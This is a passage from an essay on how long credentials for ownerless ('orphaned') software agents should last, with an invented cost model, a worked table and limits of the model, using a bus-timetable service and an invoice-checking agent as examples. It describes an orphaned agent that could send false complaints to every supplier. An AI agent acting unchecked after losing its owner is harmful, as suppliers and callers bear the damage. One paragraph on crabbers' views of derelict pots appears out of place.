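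The expiry harms only those callers. They can't renew the key, they may not know who ran the service, and one of them may miss a hospital appointment. A warning sent to the volunteer's email address would not have helped them. If the agent had spent the month before the end date telling callers that the service would stop unless the library took it over, some would probably have rung the library.

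Leaving the agent running also has risks. If the timetable changed format, it might give out wrong times for months. The case for expiry is still weaker for a harmless service with many users than for an agent like the invoice checker, which can do damage and few people would miss.

In the Virginia Institute of Marine Science survey, 10% of crabbers thought derelict pots had a positive effect on the bay, and some explained that small crabs and fish use them to hide from predators.

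### Choosing a lifetime

A simple model can show how these costs trade off. It is an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose that a credential lasts *T* years and that each renewal costs *c* dollars, mostly for the time of the person who checks the agent. Renewals then cost *c*/*T* a year. Suppose also that an agent loses its owner *r* times a year on average, and that an orphan does harm at a rate of *h* dollars a year until its credential expires. An orphan again lasts *T*/2 years on average, so the total yearly cost is

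*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2.

A longer lifetime reduces the cost of renewals and increases the harm from orphans. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*)).

If a renewal costs $5, an agent has a one-in-five chance each year of losing its owner, and an ownerless agent does $10 of harm a day ($3,650 a year), the best lifetime is √(10/730) ≈ 0.117 years, or about 43 days. If each renewal also carries a 1% chance of a mistake that causes a $2,000 outage, the average cost of a renewal rises from $5 to $25, and the best lifetime rises to about 96 days.

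| Lifetime | Renewals per year | Harm from orphans | Total per year | Total with outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 days** | $261 | $7 | $268 | $1,311 |
| **30 days** | $61 | $30 | $91 | $334 |
| **43 days** | $42 | $43 | $85 | $255 |
| **96 days** | $19 | $96 | $115 | $191 |
| **1 year** | $5 | $365 | $370 | $390 |

A rough estimate of the best lifetime is good enough, because the yearly cost changes little near it. Without outages, a 30-day credential costs only about $6 a year more than a 43-day one. Making renewals more reliable matters more than choosing the exact number of days, because the risk of outages more than doubles the yearly cost, from $85 to $191, even with the best lifetime for each case.

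By the same formula, someone who pays for every renewal but bears only a share *s* of the harm would choose a lifetime 1/√*s* times as long as the one that minimizes the total cost. An analyst who bears 1% of the harm would choose 427 days instead of 43, and the combined loss to the analyst, the firm and its suppliers would be about $431 a year instead of $85. Someone who bears none of the harm does best with a key that never expires.

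### Where the model fails

The formula works only if an orphan's credential eventually expires, so it doesn't apply to credentials that renew automatically. If a script renews the credential for a tenth of a cent, the formula gives a best lifetime of about 15 hours, but the script would keep renewing an orphan's credential however short the lifetime was.

Careless approval has a milder effect. If people approve half of orphans' renewal requests without looking, orphans last three times as long on average, and the best lifetime falls from 43 days to about 25. This assumes that people take the same care when requests come more often.

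Rare disasters are harder to allow for. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each day that a thief will use an orphan to take $100,000, the orphan also does $10 of harm a day on average, so the formula still gives 43 days. But a small supplier might not survive the theft, and the average doesn't reflect that. The firm would also struggle to estimate *h*, because with ten such orphans it would wait 1,000 days on average for the first theft, and until then its records would show no harm from them.

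In the model, harm also builds up evenly over time. That fits a lost trap, which kills a crab every two or three weeks, but software can do most of its damage at once. On the first Monday after the wholesale firm moves its orders, the invoice agent could send a false complaint to every supplier within minutes. To keep an orphaned agent running for only ten minutes on average, the firm would need a credential that lasted 20 minutes. Renewing it at $5 a time would cost more than $131,000 a year. A daily limit on the agent's complaints would protect the suppliers far more cheaply.
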